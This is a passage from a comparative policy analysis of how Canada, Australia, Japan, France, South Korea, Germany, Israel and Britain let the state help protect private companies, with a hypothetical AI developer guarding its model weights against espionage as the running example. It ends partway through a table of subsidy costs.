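A laboratory that trained models without selling a service would fall into neither category, and only the general duty would apply. European rules regulate research as a sector, but the Israeli Bill does not. A minister could add an individual company for exceptional reasons, including harm to national security, but only if it already belonged to a listed sector. The minister would have to hear the company and consult a committee with a Shin Bet representative, and the company would then have twelve months to reach the basic level of defence. Covering laboratories as a class would require an order changing the schedule, approved by the Knesset's defence committee.

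A military contract could change this. The defence minister could designate a company as essential to the defence establishment, and the January draft put Malmab in charge of enforcement for such companies. The draft covered suppliers as well as arms makers, so a developer that licensed its model to the army might get a regulator that takes espionage seriously, along with that regulator's restrictions.

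The middle category would be the least attractive for Tarn. As a digital service provider, it would have no duty to meet the basic standard or report attacks, and officials could not give it urgent preventive orders. They could still give it instructions during a severe attack, but one of the Bill's tests for a severe attack is access to a major information asset belonging to an *essential* organisation. A spy who quietly copied Tarn's weights might not meet that test, but a hacker who used Tarn's service to get into a hospital could lead officials to enter Tarn's systems.

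## Where can a state agency act inside a private company's network?

Israel's Bill would let officials work on a company's computers after a severe attack that the company had failed to contain. Canada and Australia already let a signals intelligence agency do this. In Canada the company has to ask first, while in Australia ministers can overrule the company as a last resort. Japan passed laws in 2025 that instead let officials disable the attacker's server without entering the victim's network, so the victim's permission is hardly an issue.

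### Canada: the owner has to ask

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is Canada's signals intelligence agency and its technical authority for cyber security, so it both spies and defends, as GCHQ does. Its defensive arm is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) sets out how CSE gets permission to work on a private company's systems:

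1. The minister of national defence designates the systems as important to the Government of Canada. The order can cover one company or a whole class of systems, and Parliament does not vote on it.
2. The owner or operator asks CSE in writing to do the work.
3. The head of CSE applies to the minister, sets out the facts and attaches the owner's request.
4. The minister decides personally. The work must be reasonable and proportionate, and CSE may collect only information that it needs to protect designated systems.
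5. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, reviews whether the minister's reasons are reasonable. He has 30 days, and CSE cannot start until he approves in writing.
6. The authorisation lasts up to a year. The minister can extend it by up to another year without asking the Commissioner again.

If waiting for the Commissioner would defeat the purpose, the minister can issue an emergency authorisation that lasts up to five days and that the Commissioner does not review. CSE can then apply orally, but the owner's request must still be in writing, so the Act does not let CSE defend a company's network against the company's wishes.

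If a company asks for CSE's help, an authorisation can let CSE collect anything stored on the company's system or passing through it, which in principle includes model weights. The Intelligence Commissioner's *Decision and Reasons* (2025) describes how this works for two organisations whose names are redacted. With the owners' consent, CSE installs tools that collect data and can act against an intruder, automatically or on an analyst's instruction. CSE deletes unassessed data within 12 months but can keep whatever it judges necessary or essential for as long as it remains useful. It can use the data it keeps to protect other systems and to support other parts of its mandate, including foreign intelligence.

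Both organisations asked CSE to disguise their proprietary information before sharing it with anyone else. An AI developer should put the same condition in its letter and list the servers it wants CSE to avoid.

### How often Canada has used the power

The Commissioner approved one authorisation for non-federal systems in 2021, two each in 2022 and 2023, three in 2024 and five in 2025, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). He rejected none. Many of the 13 renewed earlier authorisations, so they covered fewer than 13 organisations.

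Few of those organisations are companies. Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026), a post on a blog that follows CSE, concludes that only one of the authorisations in force in 2025 covered non-governmental organisations. The others seem to cover provinces and territories. The non-governmental authorisation began in 2021 with a single company and added two more organisations in July 2025. The blogger guesses that the organisations are in telecommunications, but the published decisions do not confirm this.

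CSE's help for that first company was supposed to be temporary. By 2024 the Commissioner was openly asking whether commercial security products would ever be enough without CSE's. An AI developer should also expect to need CSE's help for a long time, since a state that wants the developer's weights will probably keep trying after CSE has removed the first intruder.

CSE helps far more companies than these figures suggest, because it needs an authorisation only when its work would otherwise break another law or intrude on somebody's reasonable expectation of privacy. In the year to March 2026 it responded to 1,688 incidents affecting Canadian organisations outside the federal government (Communications Security Establishment (2026)). In 1,188 of them, about 70%, CSE spotted the problem and told the victim. Its annual report does not give the severity of these incidents, and a notice about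 an unpatched server may count the same as one about a foreign spy.

Once a system is designated, CSE can also defend it without a request from the owner by attacking the attacker's equipment abroad. The defence minister must authorise these operations after consulting the foreign minister, and the Commissioner has no part in approving them. In 2025 CSE used this power against a phishing campaign aimed at federal institutions and designated systems, and it reports that it disrupted the attacker's infrastructure.

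In a separate operation that year, CSE deleted a large amount of data that a ransomware gang had stolen and was advertising for sale. Of the operations these agencies have made public, this comes closest to undoing a data theft. The same approach might work against a criminal trying to sell a stolen model, but a foreign intelligence service would probably have moved the weights to a computer that CSE couldn't reach.

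### Warnings from Canada's security service

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) is Canada's equivalent of Britain's MI5. Until 2024, its governing Act mostly limited it to sharing classified information within the federal government, so it could give companies little more than general briefings. In June 2024, Parliament passed a law against foreign interference that also allows CSIS to disclose information to any person or organisation to help build resilience against threats to Canada's security.

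CSIS can use this provision to share information with a company like Tarn only if it has already given the information to a federal department that has a use for it. The information must not include personal details about a Canadian or anyone in Canada other than the person receiving it, or name any Canadian company other than the recipient. CSIS could therefore warn Tarn that a particular foreign investment fund was a front. But it could not use this provision to tell Tarn that one of its engineers in Toronto was meeting an intelligence officer or that a Canadian supplier was compromised, which are two of the things Tarn would most like to know.

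### A Canadian bill that would compel

If passed, Canada's Bill C-8 would let the federal cabinet designate vital services and systems, and would require their operators to run security programmes, report incidents and obey cabinet's cyber security directions, according to the Parliament of Canada's summary. In May 2026 the Bill was before a Senate committee. The Commissioner told senators that it could give CSE access to private information without independent oversight, a concern the House of Commons had declined to act on. The Bill would not, however, let CSE enter operators' networks uninvited.

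### Australia: entry as a last resort

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's counterpart of CSE and GCHQ, helps companies after an attack if they want help, and most cases go no further. For those that do, Part 3A of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament added in 2021, gives the government three powers.

The head of the Department of Home Affairs has to apply to the minister for home affairs before using any of them. According to the Department of Home Affairs, the minister must be satisfied that the incident affects a critical infrastructure asset, that there is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's national interests, and that no other regulatory regime could resolve it. The powers are:

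- *An information-gathering direction* requires the company to tell the government what it knows.
- *An action direction* requires the company to do something specific, such as disconnect a server. The company must have been unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself, and the order must be proportionate and technically feasible. Disobeying it is a crime.
- *An intervention request* asks ASD to do the work. It is available only if an action direction would not be a practical and effective response, and the prime minister and the defence minister must both agree.

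Under an intervention request, ASD staff can examine and alter computers, install software, copy or delete data, and disconnect machines or take them away. They may not use these powers to attack whoever is responsible for the incident. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. The minister must normally consult the company first, but can skip this if the delay would make the response ineffective.

Most review of an intervention happens afterwards. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022), the government's guidance on Part 3A, says that the minister must use the powers personally and that Parliament's intelligence committee receives reports. An independent inspector-general oversees ASD's conduct. A company has little chance of stopping an intervention in court, because Parliament excluded these decisions from the statute that Australians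 ordinarily use to challenge officials, leaving only judicial review under the constitution.

There seems to be no public record of ministers using their power to send in ASD. When the power was new, the law firm Lander & Rogers expected ministers to use it sparingly, because they must make a technical and legal assessment in a hurry and follow prescriptive steps for the authorisation to be lawful. The power could still have an effect if rarely used, because a company that knows ministers can send ASD in has a reason to invite ASD first.

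In April 2026 the government proposed wider ministerial powers of direction and tougher penalties, along with stronger risk-management duties for assets it considers high risk, according to Lane, Jones and colleagues (2026), writing for a law firm.

### What Australian agencies may do with a company's report

In November 2024 Australia limited by statute what regulators can do with a company's report to a security agency. If a company voluntarily tells ASD about an incident, ASD may pass the information on only for a list of permitted purposes. With a few exceptions, nobody may use the information to investigate or punish the company for breaking civil or regulatory rules. The company also keeps any legal privilege in what it hands over. Britain's NCSC makes a similar promise, but only in an agreement with one regulator.

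Under this "limited use" rule, a regulator can still use its own powers to demand the same facts from the company, and police can use the information in a criminal case. The permitted purposes also include the work of the intelligence agencies, so what a company tells ASD's defenders can reach ASD's spies, as it can at GCHQ.

Information that a company is compelled to supply falls under separate rules in the critical infrastructure law, which the Australian Government (2024) rewrote at about the same time.

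### Japan: acting on the attacker's server

On 16 May 2025 Japan's parliament passed legislation for what the government calls active cyber defence. It gives the state powers over the cables that carry internet traffic and the servers that attackers use, but not over the victim's network.

Operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and railways must report breaches and tell the government about the important equipment they use. They can also agree to share data about their network traffic. Under certain conditions, the government can separately collect traffic data from telecoms networks and analyse it for signs of attack.

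Japan's cyber defense law lets the state collect communications without consent when at least one end is abroad, and analysts may keep only technical data such as network addresses and times. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) says that the state will also monitor communications within Japan. Cybersecurity Help's *Japan passes cybersecurity law granting powers for preemptive defense* is closer to the statute, saying that the law prohibits surveillance of domestic communications and of message content. Critics object to the law despite these limits, because Japan's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications.

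Once Japanese officials have found a server that an attacker is using, they can break into it and disable it, for example by deleting harmful programs from it. Specially appointed police officers handle most cases, but the prime minister can send in the Self-Defense Forces, the country's military, against an especially sophisticated and organised attack from abroad on important systems. The police may act only where there is an urgent risk of serious harm to life, health or property. They need approval from an independent commission, or must notify it afterwards if there was no time to ask. They also consult the foreign minister if the server is in another country.

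In March 2026, Japan's cabinet set 1 October 2026 as the start of operations, according to Jiji Press, while the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* gives 2027. Both dates can be right, because the law starts in phases and takes full effect by 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*. The Diet allowed the longest preparation time, up to two and a half years, for collecting traffic data without consent. The police could therefore have the power to disable hostile servers for about a year before they can collect this data, which is one of the main means of finding those servers.

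### One intrusion in three countries

Suppose Tarn's security team notices an intruder using an engineer's account to copy the model's weights from a rented data centre to a server in a third country. The intruder keeps the transfer down to 50 megabits per second to avoid attention, so copying two terabytes takes a little under four days.

| | Canada | Australia | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act, and where | CSE, on Tarn's systems | ASD, on the data centre's systems | Police, on the attacker's server |
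| How soon | Within days under an emergency authorisation, otherwise up to 30 days for the Commissioner's review | As soon as three ministers agree | Once police find the server and the legal test is met |
| Whose consent | Tarn or the data centre operator must ask in writing | Nobody's, though the government normally consults the operator | Nobody's |
| Who reviews it | The Commissioner, beforehand except in an emergency | An inspector-general and a parliamentary committee, afterwards | An independent commission, beforehand if there is time |
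| Does Tarn qualify? | If the minister designates its systems | Usually only through its data centre | Not as critical infrastructure |

In all three countries, Tarn can stop the copying sooner than the state can by disconnecting the storage server. It then needs the state to find out how the intruder got in, whether he is still elsewhere in the cluster, and who sent him.

*Canada.* The emergency route could be fast enough if the minister had already designated Tarn's systems. The designation order in force, from August 2020, covers classes of systems, and its annex for individually named organisations was empty when the Commissioner looked at it in 2025. His office gives health, energy and telecommunications as examples of qualifying sectors, but nothing in the Act stops a minister from adding an AI developer. Ministers have used the same power to designate the systems of the Ukrainian,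 Latvian and Lithuanian governments, which suggests they read "of importance to the Government of Canada" broadly. But Tarn would need the defence minister to decide within four days that a company of three hundred people is important enough to designate.

Tarn also rents its machines, so it should agree with the data centre beforehand which of the two will sign the request. Installing the tools can also take time. According to the 2025 decision, one approved tool was still missing from one organisation's network about a year after the Commissioner had rushed his approval through, a delay he said was not CSE's fault.

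*Australia.* Tarn would call ASD, which could start helping with Tarn's consent. The last-resort power would matter only if somebody refused to cooperate, for example if the data centre operator would not cut a link because other customers depend on it. The minister could then order the operator to cut it, and ASD would intervene only if the order could not work.

The Act covers the data centre only in some circumstances. The version in force on 4 June 2026 (Australian Government 2026) includes critical data storage or processing assets, which are broadly commercial facilities that serve government bodies or hold important data for the operators of other critical infrastructure. A data centre with a state health department as a tenant would probably count, but one that served only Tarn would not. Tarn might itself count if it sold its model to the Australian government as an online service,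 since that is arguably data processing. The minister would also have to decide that theft of the weights seriously threatened national security. As with the test in Israel's Bill, Tarn could make that case more easily for a model with dangerous abilities.

In Japan, Tarn would report the theft voluntarily, because AI development and data centres were not among the sectors with a duty to report when the Diet passed the 2025 law on active cyber defence. To disable the server, police would have to show that copying the weights risked serious harm to property or people. They might manage this, but lawmakers mainly had in mind attacks that shut down power or transport. If police disabled the server halfway through the transfer, the thief would have half a model, which is probably of little use. If they disabled it on the fifth day, the weights would already be somewhere else. The intruder would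 also still be in Tarn's cluster, and the law does not provide for anyone to remove him. Police may also withhold details of his identity unless Tarn has staff cleared under Japan's separate vetting law.

### Speed against trust

Each of these laws lets the state act faster by postponing or dropping a check. Canada's emergency route leaves out the Commissioner, Australia's minister can skip consulting the company, and Japan's police can notify their commission after the event. That is tolerable when a power station is about to fail and a day's delay could kill people. The case for weakening checks is weaker when someone is stealing model weights, because the company can stop the copying itself and has a strong reason to do so.

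The main delay in responding to a theft usually comes before any official is involved, while the company notices the intruder and then decides whether to tell anybody. Fear of what happens after it reports makes that decision slower. A developer has less reason to hesitate if it knows CSE will do only what it has asked for in writing than if it might be unable to send the agency away. Australia's limits on reusing reports also reduce this fear, and probably help a frightened company more than the intervention power does.

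The argument for compulsion is that a company's refusal can hurt others. A data centre operator protecting its revenue might leave an intruder free to move from Tarn's machines to a hospital's. Australia's conditions suit that case fairly well, since ministers must show that the company is unwilling or unable to act and that an order would not be enough. They suit a lone AI laboratory less well, because ASD's staff would not be familiar with its cluster and could ruin weeks of training by disconnecting the wrong machine.

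Canada's experience suggests that a state agency can act quickly and still have the network owner's consent if the owner requests protection before anything goes wrong. One set of systems that came under CSE's protection in 2025 had suffered no known compromise, according to Lux Ex Umbra, and the arrangement for the northern territories has also become preventive. An early request means CSE's sensors are already in place when an intruder arrives, and they can respond automatically under an authorisation that a judge has reviewed.

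The drawback is that CSE, a foreign-intelligence agency, would have a permanent presence on Tarn's network and hold a year's worth of its data. Tarn could limit this by asking for sensors on its office network and where its cluster meets the internet, but not on the machines that hold the weights. CSE would then miss an insider who never left the inner network, but it would have a good chance of detecting two terabytes leaving the cluster.

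## What do companies gain and give up when a state designates their technology as protected?

French law targets insiders more directly than Canada's network sensors do. The state can make a laboratory a restricted area, and a minister then has a say over each person who wants to work there. South Korea lists the technology itself and controls its sale abroad. Germany and Japan also vet private-sector employees, but mainly so that they can handle government secrets.

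### How a laboratory becomes a French restricted zone

France calls its scheme the protection of the nation's scientific and technical potential, or PPST. Its strongest tool is the restricted zone (*zone à régime restrictif*, ZRR), a closed area that can be a whole building, one floor or a single laboratory. A 2011 decree created the zones, and their legal basis is an article of the criminal code on places that matter to national defence. Six ministries run them, according to a Sénat report, and a secretariat under the prime minister coordinates the work.

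The French government's official manual, *Instruction interministérielle relative à la mise en œuvre du dispositif de protection* (2025), has a ministry score a laboratory's work from 0 to 3 on each of four risks: harm to France's economic interests, help to a foreign army, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and terrorism. A single point on any risk makes the laboratory a "protected unit", and the minister may then consider creating a zone there. Economic harm alone is enough, so a developer would not have to show that the theft of its weights would stop a hospital or a power station. A leading model would probably score on the first two risks, and one that could help somebody make a pathogen might score on all four.

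A company can ask for this assessment. It signs an agreement with the ministry that sets out what it will report and how it will protect the work, and that can also commit the state to helping. Public laboratories have no such choice, because the reporting duties bind them directly. Officials may want to visit the site, sometimes with agents of the DGSI, France's domestic security service, but they need the company's permission to enter.

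The agreement doesn't give the company a veto, though. The minister alone decides whether to create a zone, and the decision binds the company. If a company ignores repeated requests for the paperwork, the minister can create the zone without it. The state may also require a zone before it approves a foreign investor or pays a subsidy, so a developer raising money abroad could easily encounter the scheme.

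Tarn could decide who enters a zone around its weights in its part of the data centre, even though it rents the space. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2024-430 du 14 mai 2024* (2024), in force since 1 January 2025, allows the order creating a zone to put a company other than the owner of the premises in charge of admissions, if the work there is done on that company's behalf.

### Getting a person approved

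Each candidate fills in a form, and the company passes it to the ministry. A senior security official there gives an opinion on the minister's behalf. The company must refuse the candidate if the opinion is unfavourable, and can still refuse if it is favourable.

The ministry has two months to answer, and silence counts as an unfavourable opinion, so an overloaded ministry can block a recruit by not responding. The candidate is also refused if the company doesn't answer within three months. Nobody has to give the candidate reasons, but the candidate can appeal to the company or the ministry, or go to an administrative court. An approval lasts up to five years, and the minister can withdraw it at any time.

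The ministry can ask for the candidate's previous address, five years of foreign travel, the spouse's employer and the parents' nationalities. It can also order a security inquiry, which may draw on government databases. Le Snesup (2025), the magazine of a union of university teachers, says that the intelligence services screen candidates. The company learns only the outcome of the inquiry. Afterwards, the employee must report changes in foreign ties, including scholarships and prizes from foreign organisations.

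Britain's NPSA cannot offer this check, and the SL5 Task Force tries to imitate it with its private vetting scheme. The employer doesn't see the intelligence files, but someone with access to them has reviewed them, even when the secrets at stake belong entirely to the company.

The rules vary with the kind of access:

| Person | What they need |
|---|---|
| New engineer, doctoral student or contractor | A favourable opinion, then the company's approval |
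| Employee already working there when the zone opens | The company's approval, with a favourable opinion presumed the first time |
| Holder of a defence clearance whose job requires entry | The same, with a favourable opinion presumed |
| Cleaner or guard | One favourable opinion, normally good for the same minister's other zones |
| Visitor who takes no part in the work | The company's permission, and an entry in a log kept for five years |
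| Inspector acting for a foreign state | A favourable opinion, then the company's approval |
| Anyone who logs in from outside | The same as a person who walks in |

The last row matters most to an AI developer. If Tarn had a team in Paris and another in San Francisco, every American engineer with access to the zone's network would need a French minister's favourable opinion, as would an outside contractor who administered the servers remotely.

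### What the company gets in return

Entering a restricted zone without permission is a crime punishable by six months in prison and a fine of €7,500. Those penalties won't deter a professional spy, but the offence lets a prosecutor charge an intruder without having to prove what he took. Because the offence is entering the zone, a hacker working from abroad would more naturally be charged under the ordinary law on computer crime, which carries higher penalties if he acted for a foreign state or company.

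French law punishes the theft itself much more heavily. Collecting information in order to hand it to a foreign power carries up to ten years in prison and a €150,000 fine, and handing it over carries up to fifteen years and €225,000. Both crimes require that use of the information could harm the nation's fundamental interests, which include essential parts of its scientific potential. The recipient can be a foreign company, so a prosecutor would not need to show that an intelligence officer was involved. That could matter in a case like Linwei Ding's. These crimes also apply outside the zones, but a zone would probably help the prosecutor because the state would already have recorded that the work was sensitive.

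In exchange, the company has to report major computer incidents within 24 hours to the ministry, the security services and ANSSI, the national cyber agency. It must tell the ministry before a foreign delegation visits and before the company changes ownership. It must also put up signs at every entrance, about 40 by 30 centimetres and legible at night. The signs warn careless people not to enter, but they also show spies where the zone is, even though its status is information for restricted circulation.

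The fines for neglecting these duties are small. A company that lets someone in without approval, or fails to put up the signs, can be fined at most €1,500 per breach, far less than under Israel's Bill, and the manual treats prosecution as a last resort. The French state influences the company mainly through its say over who works there.

The scheme imposes no general control on publications or patents, though a company may add its own review in exceptional cases. It sets no technical standard for doors or locks. It also does not require hardware limits on outgoing data, so a zone would strengthen Tarn's defences much more against insiders than against hackers.

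### Why a vital operator is something else

France has a separate scheme for operators of vital importance, which run installations the country cannot do without. The state designates them, and under a 2013 law the prime minister sets binding security rules for their most important computer systems. ANSSI prepares those rules and can have the systems inspected, and the operators must report incidents. (In April 2025 France had still to write a European directive on critical infrastructure into its own law, so these duties were due to change.)

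Vital operators have to keep working through sabotage, terrorism or a flood, while a restricted zone is meant to stop people from taking knowledge away. A laboratory that trained models and sold nothing would make a poor vital operator, because it could shut for a month without the public noticing, but it could be an obvious candidate for a restricted zone.

Some companies fall under both schemes, and the French government warns ministries not to assume that the two should have the same boundary. Inside a zone, ANSSI's role is closer to that of Britain's NCSC. It receives reports of major incidents and publishes advice, such as *Protection numérique du potentiel scientifique et technique de la nation*, a guide to protecting data held in zones at public and private bodies.

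### South Korea's list

Moon's *Addition of National Core Technologies Including Samsung and SK Ultra-Small Image Sensors* defines the "national core technologies" that South Korea protects as those whose leak abroad could seriously harm national security and the economy. A government committee deliberates on the list and the industry minister publishes it. In January 2021 the list had 71 entries in 12 fields, including image sensors of a micrometre or less, which were added that month. The Asia Business Daily's *The 49th Industrial Technology Protection Committee Meeting Held* describes a revision of 31 technologies in February 2024 that included removals and changes to the criteria.

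An entry like the one for image sensors works because it relies on a fixed unit, the micrometre. A similar entry for AI models would be hard to write, because a performance threshold that covered only the best laboratory's work when the committee met could cover half the industry's a year later.

A company's obligations before selling protected technology abroad depend on who paid for the research. Under South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act, a company that developed a listed technology with government research money needs the minister's approval to export it, which includes transferring or licensing it to a foreign company. A company that paid for its own research must notify the ministry in advance, and the minister can stop the export if it threatens national security. The same distinction applies to foreign takeovers. If Tarn were Korean and its technology were on the list,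 one early government grant could mean that a later sale to a foreign buyer required approval instead of notification, which would matter to investors who hope to sell to a large American company.

Companies seem to find the export procedure slow. When the ministry added hydrogen power and high-speed rail technologies in July 2024, its director of trade security promised to handle export procedures promptly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *New Designation of 'National Core Technologies' Including Hydrogen Power Generation*.

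In return, the holder gets some help from the National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's main intelligence agency. The NIS advises companies on protecting industrial secrets, collects intelligence on attempts to steal them, and passes cases to police and prosecutors. A holder that discovers or suspects a leak must report it to the ministry and to the intelligence or investigative authorities, and can ask them to act. The law also punishes taking a core technology abroad more severely than ordinary trade-secret theft. But it doesn't provide for a check on each recruit, as French law does.

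#### Is any AI technology on it?

As of March 2026 there were 79 national core technologies, according to The Asia Business Daily. They were among 513 technologies designated under four statutes. The government planned to regroup all 513 into 19 fields, one of which is AI and software. The existence of that field doesn't mean that AI is among the 79, because most of the 513 are on lists that bring money or support, such as the 365 that qualify for tax incentives.

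The clearest AI case is on one of the supportive lists. In October 2025 the science ministry confirmed an AI system for diagnosing heart disease as a national strategic technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Confirms 'AI Heart Disease Diagnosis Technology'* (2025). That status comes from a law on fostering technology. Another category, "advanced technology", can bring tax cuts and cash grants to companies that apply for a certificate, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains. It also makes the technology protected under the same Act as the core list, but does not put it on that list. A founder could easily receive one of these designations and think it carried the protection or export restrictions of another.

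The core-technology announcements of 2021 and 2024 covered fields such as chips, cars, steel, nuclear power and hydrogen. A developer planning a foreign sale should not assume the covered fields will stay the same, because The Korea Times (2026) reported that the government planned to overhaul its strategic technology framework in the first half of 2026, partly because of AI and security. The Act lets a company ask the ministry whether its technology counts as core technology, and it is better to ask before negotiating with a buyer.

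### Vetting in Germany and Japan

Germany vets private-sector employees under its Security Clearance Check Act. The economy ministry runs the scheme for industry, and the domestic intelligence service helps with the checks, which have three levels depending on how secret the material is. A company normally enters the scheme when a public body wants to give it a classified contract, and it cannot sign up on its own just to have its engineers checked.

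The Act could also cover business and invention secrets, which can count as classified information if the public interest requires secrecy. An official body has to classify them or have them classified, so Tarn could not classify its own weights to get its staff vetted. A German ministry could in principle decide that Tarn's model was too dangerous to leave unclassified. Tarn's staff would then be vetted, but the company would also have to follow government rules about who could see its main product.

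Germany also checks people in sensitive posts at facilities that are vital to life or defence, to prevent sabotage. These checks don't depend on state secrets, which makes them the closest German equivalent to the French zone. But the government decides which kinds of facility count, and it had power, transport and communications in mind more than research laboratories.

Japan's newer scheme is set out in the *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024; official English text from Japanese Law Translation), which came into force on 16 May 2025. Japan already classified information on defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, and the new law added matters like critical infrastructure and semiconductors. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune's *Establishment of a Security Clearance System in the Economic Security Sector* gives government analyses of supply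 chains and information received from foreign governments through joint research as examples of what the law covers. An agency can share such information with a private company when it sees a need to.

The company's employees then go through the same vetting as officials. APP's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes* lists past jobs, criminal records, foreign travel and drinking habits among the subjects of the checks, and reports that critics call them an unwarranted invasion of privacy. An employee who leaks the information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to five million yen, or both, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Summary of the Act on the Protection and Utilization*. An agency can rely on another agency's clearance of the same person if it is less than ten years old.

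The law covers information that the government holds, as Mondaq's *Cabinet decision on the bill to establish a security clearance system* explains, so Tarn's weights would not qualify, however valuable they were. Tarn also couldn't have an engineer cleared for a government project and then rely on that clearance for work on the weights, because the law forbids using clearance results for other purposes.

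Clearance would still be useful to Tarn in Japan, because the police or a ministry could tell a cleared head of security things they would otherwise have to keep from her, such as who was behind an attack. That would improve the warnings Tarn gets, but it would not involve checking the people who handle its weights.

### Do the checks slow hiring and drive researchers away?

The most specific complaints come from French academics. In *De la PPST des laboratoires publics de recherche en informatique*, Jézéquel (2018), the head of IRISA, a public computing laboratory in Brittany, opposed the state's plan to put zones in laboratories like his. He accepted that the threat was real and that zones probably suited military laboratories or the atomic energy commission, but he thought them completely unsuited to public computing research.

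His distinction is sound and may favour zones for some AI companies. A public computing laboratory publishes most of its work and depends on a steady flow of doctoral students, so a zone would greatly hinder it to protect the little it keeps secret. A developer that never intends to release its model weights is more like the laboratories he exempted from his criticism.

More recently, the union has complained that the state has taken protection too far. Le Snesup (2026) argues that the rules of 2024 and 2025 extended zones to research where nobody could plausibly invoke national security or defence, and that university security officers were turning from teachers into censors. The union also attacked article 19 of the bill for the 2026 military programming law, under which a minister would identify individual researchers whose knowledge needed protecting. Employers would propose names, but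 the minister would not be bound by them, and the researchers would face criminal penalties. The union expected this to restrict academics' freedom to move between jobs. In March 2026 the national council for higher education rejected the articles on research by 53 votes to 6, with 5 abstentions.

The council only advises. The law appeared in August in the Journal officiel de la République française (2026). Anyone offered a job in a zone should check whether the final text kept, changed or dropped article 19, and whether the article covers company staff. A restriction that still applies after someone leaves would probably deter recruits more than a two-month wait.

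The union's article shows that many academics resent the scheme, but it doesn't count the candidates refused or the researchers who went elsewhere. The union also represents people whose careers depend on publishing and travelling. Engineers at AI companies have usually signed confidentiality agreements already, and may mind the scheme less.

The government has written the rules to address some of the complaints. Ministers must keep a zone no larger than protection requires. Staff already in place keep working, as the table shows, and students attending ordinary degree courses count as visitors. If a ministry has doubts about a candidate, it can work with the laboratory to find a less sensitive place or subject, or approve a shorter stay. Working scientists also help the research ministry score laboratories. These concessions are sensible, but rejected candidates from abroad still get no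 reasons.

The delay is easier to estimate than the deterrence. If Tarn wants to hire an engineer from a rival in Paris for a job that requires access to its zone, approval has to come before the employment contract, and a prudent engineer won't resign until he has signed that contract. French engineers commonly owe three months' notice, so Tarn might have to wait five months, two for approval and three for notice. A competitor without a zone could hire the same engineer in three. In a field where good engineers get several offers at once, he may well accept another one.

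Tarn could avoid much of this by hiring people into jobs outside the zone and moving them in once the ministry agrees, but only if the zone is small. If it covered all 300 staff, there would be nowhere to put a new recruit, but if it covered only the machines that hold the weights and the 40 or so people who need to work on them, most hiring could carry on as before. But the other 260 would not be checked, and some of them would know training methods that are also worth stealing.

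## Who pays for the protection, and is there evidence that it works?

A French ministry screens a company's recruits at public expense, though the company has to wait for the result. In other countries too, the state seems to pay for its own advice, warnings and checks, while the company pays for whatever it then has to build or buy and bears the loss from whatever it has to give up. For example, NPSA's guidance on data centres is free, but the company pays for the locked cage around its servers.

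It is fair for an ordinary company to pay for its own protection, because it keeps most of the benefit. An AI developer is a harder case, because much of the harm from the theft of a dangerous model would fall on other people. The Israeli government uses this kind of argument to justify compulsory security measures, but the same reasoning also supports subsidies.

### What the British government subsidises

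The security review is the subsidy that best suits a young AI company. According to Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, a review cost £3,000 including VAT in October 2026, of which the government paid £2,500 and the company £500. The company also gets a £300 voucher towards a Cyber Essentials certificate. The company must have fewer than 250 staff, work in a qualifying field (AI is one) and complete a follow-up six months later. Selected officials at the business department, Innovate UK, NPSA and NCSC can read the reviewer's report.

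The UK government offered up to 500 places when it launched the scheme in July 2025, according to its *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*. The current round offers just over 300 grants, first come, first served, until 31 January 2027, and the government plans to support up to 1,000 organisations by 2029. These figures count places on offer, so they don't show how many companies have completed a review.

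The grant pays for the review but not for anything the reviewer recommends. It also excludes penetration testing, in which a hired specialist tries to break into the company's network.

On 3 November 2026 Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, announced a separate £2.4 million fund that takes 75% off a small or medium-sized company's first Cyber Essentials certificate, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). Fees start at £320 plus VAT, according to *Cyber Essentials Plus guide 2026* (2026), a web page by the security consultancy Pyralink. At that fee the discount is worth £240 and the fund would cover 10,000 certificates, or fewer if larger companies with higher fees apply. British organisations obtained about that many certificates in total in one quarter, based on the figure in SC Media UK's *UK pledges £90M for SME cyber resilience*.

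Small AI companies used to get more support. In August 2024 NCSC launched a funded programme to help companies reach the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus. Companies with up to 49 staff that were developing fundamental AI technologies qualified, according to WiredGov's *NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Plus Scheme* (2024). The programme closed to emerging technologies in late March 2025, according to Innovate UK's *NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Programme*. Northern Ireland's version, the *NI Cyber Essentials Funded Programme*, accepts AI developers of the same size.

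The UK Space Agency will pay for up to three days of a security professional's time for a space company with fewer than 250 staff, according to its *Cyber security consultancy support, plus assessment and certification*. This is more generous than the free half-hour call with an NCSC-approved adviser that a small AI company can get when preparing for the certificate, according to the UK government.

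### Help in kind elsewhere

In the other countries, an AI developer could hope for help with costs mostly through work that officials do themselves. Canada's CSE installs its own sensors for the few companies under its protection, so those companies get monitoring that a British company would have to buy. In France the state may agree to help, but the company still has to run the restricted zone itself. South Korea's tax cuts and cash grants are for developing a technology, and companies don't have to spend them on protecting it. Under Israel's Bill, the organisations covered would pay for the basic level of defence themselves.

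Singapore, though not one of the eight countries, has a subsidy similar to Britain's. The government takes between $250 and $650 off the certification fee, depending on how many devices a company has, and adds $50 to $100 for AI security, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Certification for the Cyber Essentials Mark*. These sums are also small. Governments seem much more willing to pay for certification than for the security work it requires.

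### One company's bill

Tarn has 300 staff, too many for a subsidised review, so the table is for a Tarn a few years younger, with 40 staff and 15 new hires in the year. The price of the review and the value of the voucher are published figures. The other figures are assumptions, chosen to give a plausible first-year bill for a company that takes the reviewer's advice seriously.

| Item | Full price | With subsidy |
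|---|---|---|
| Security review | £3,000 | £500 |
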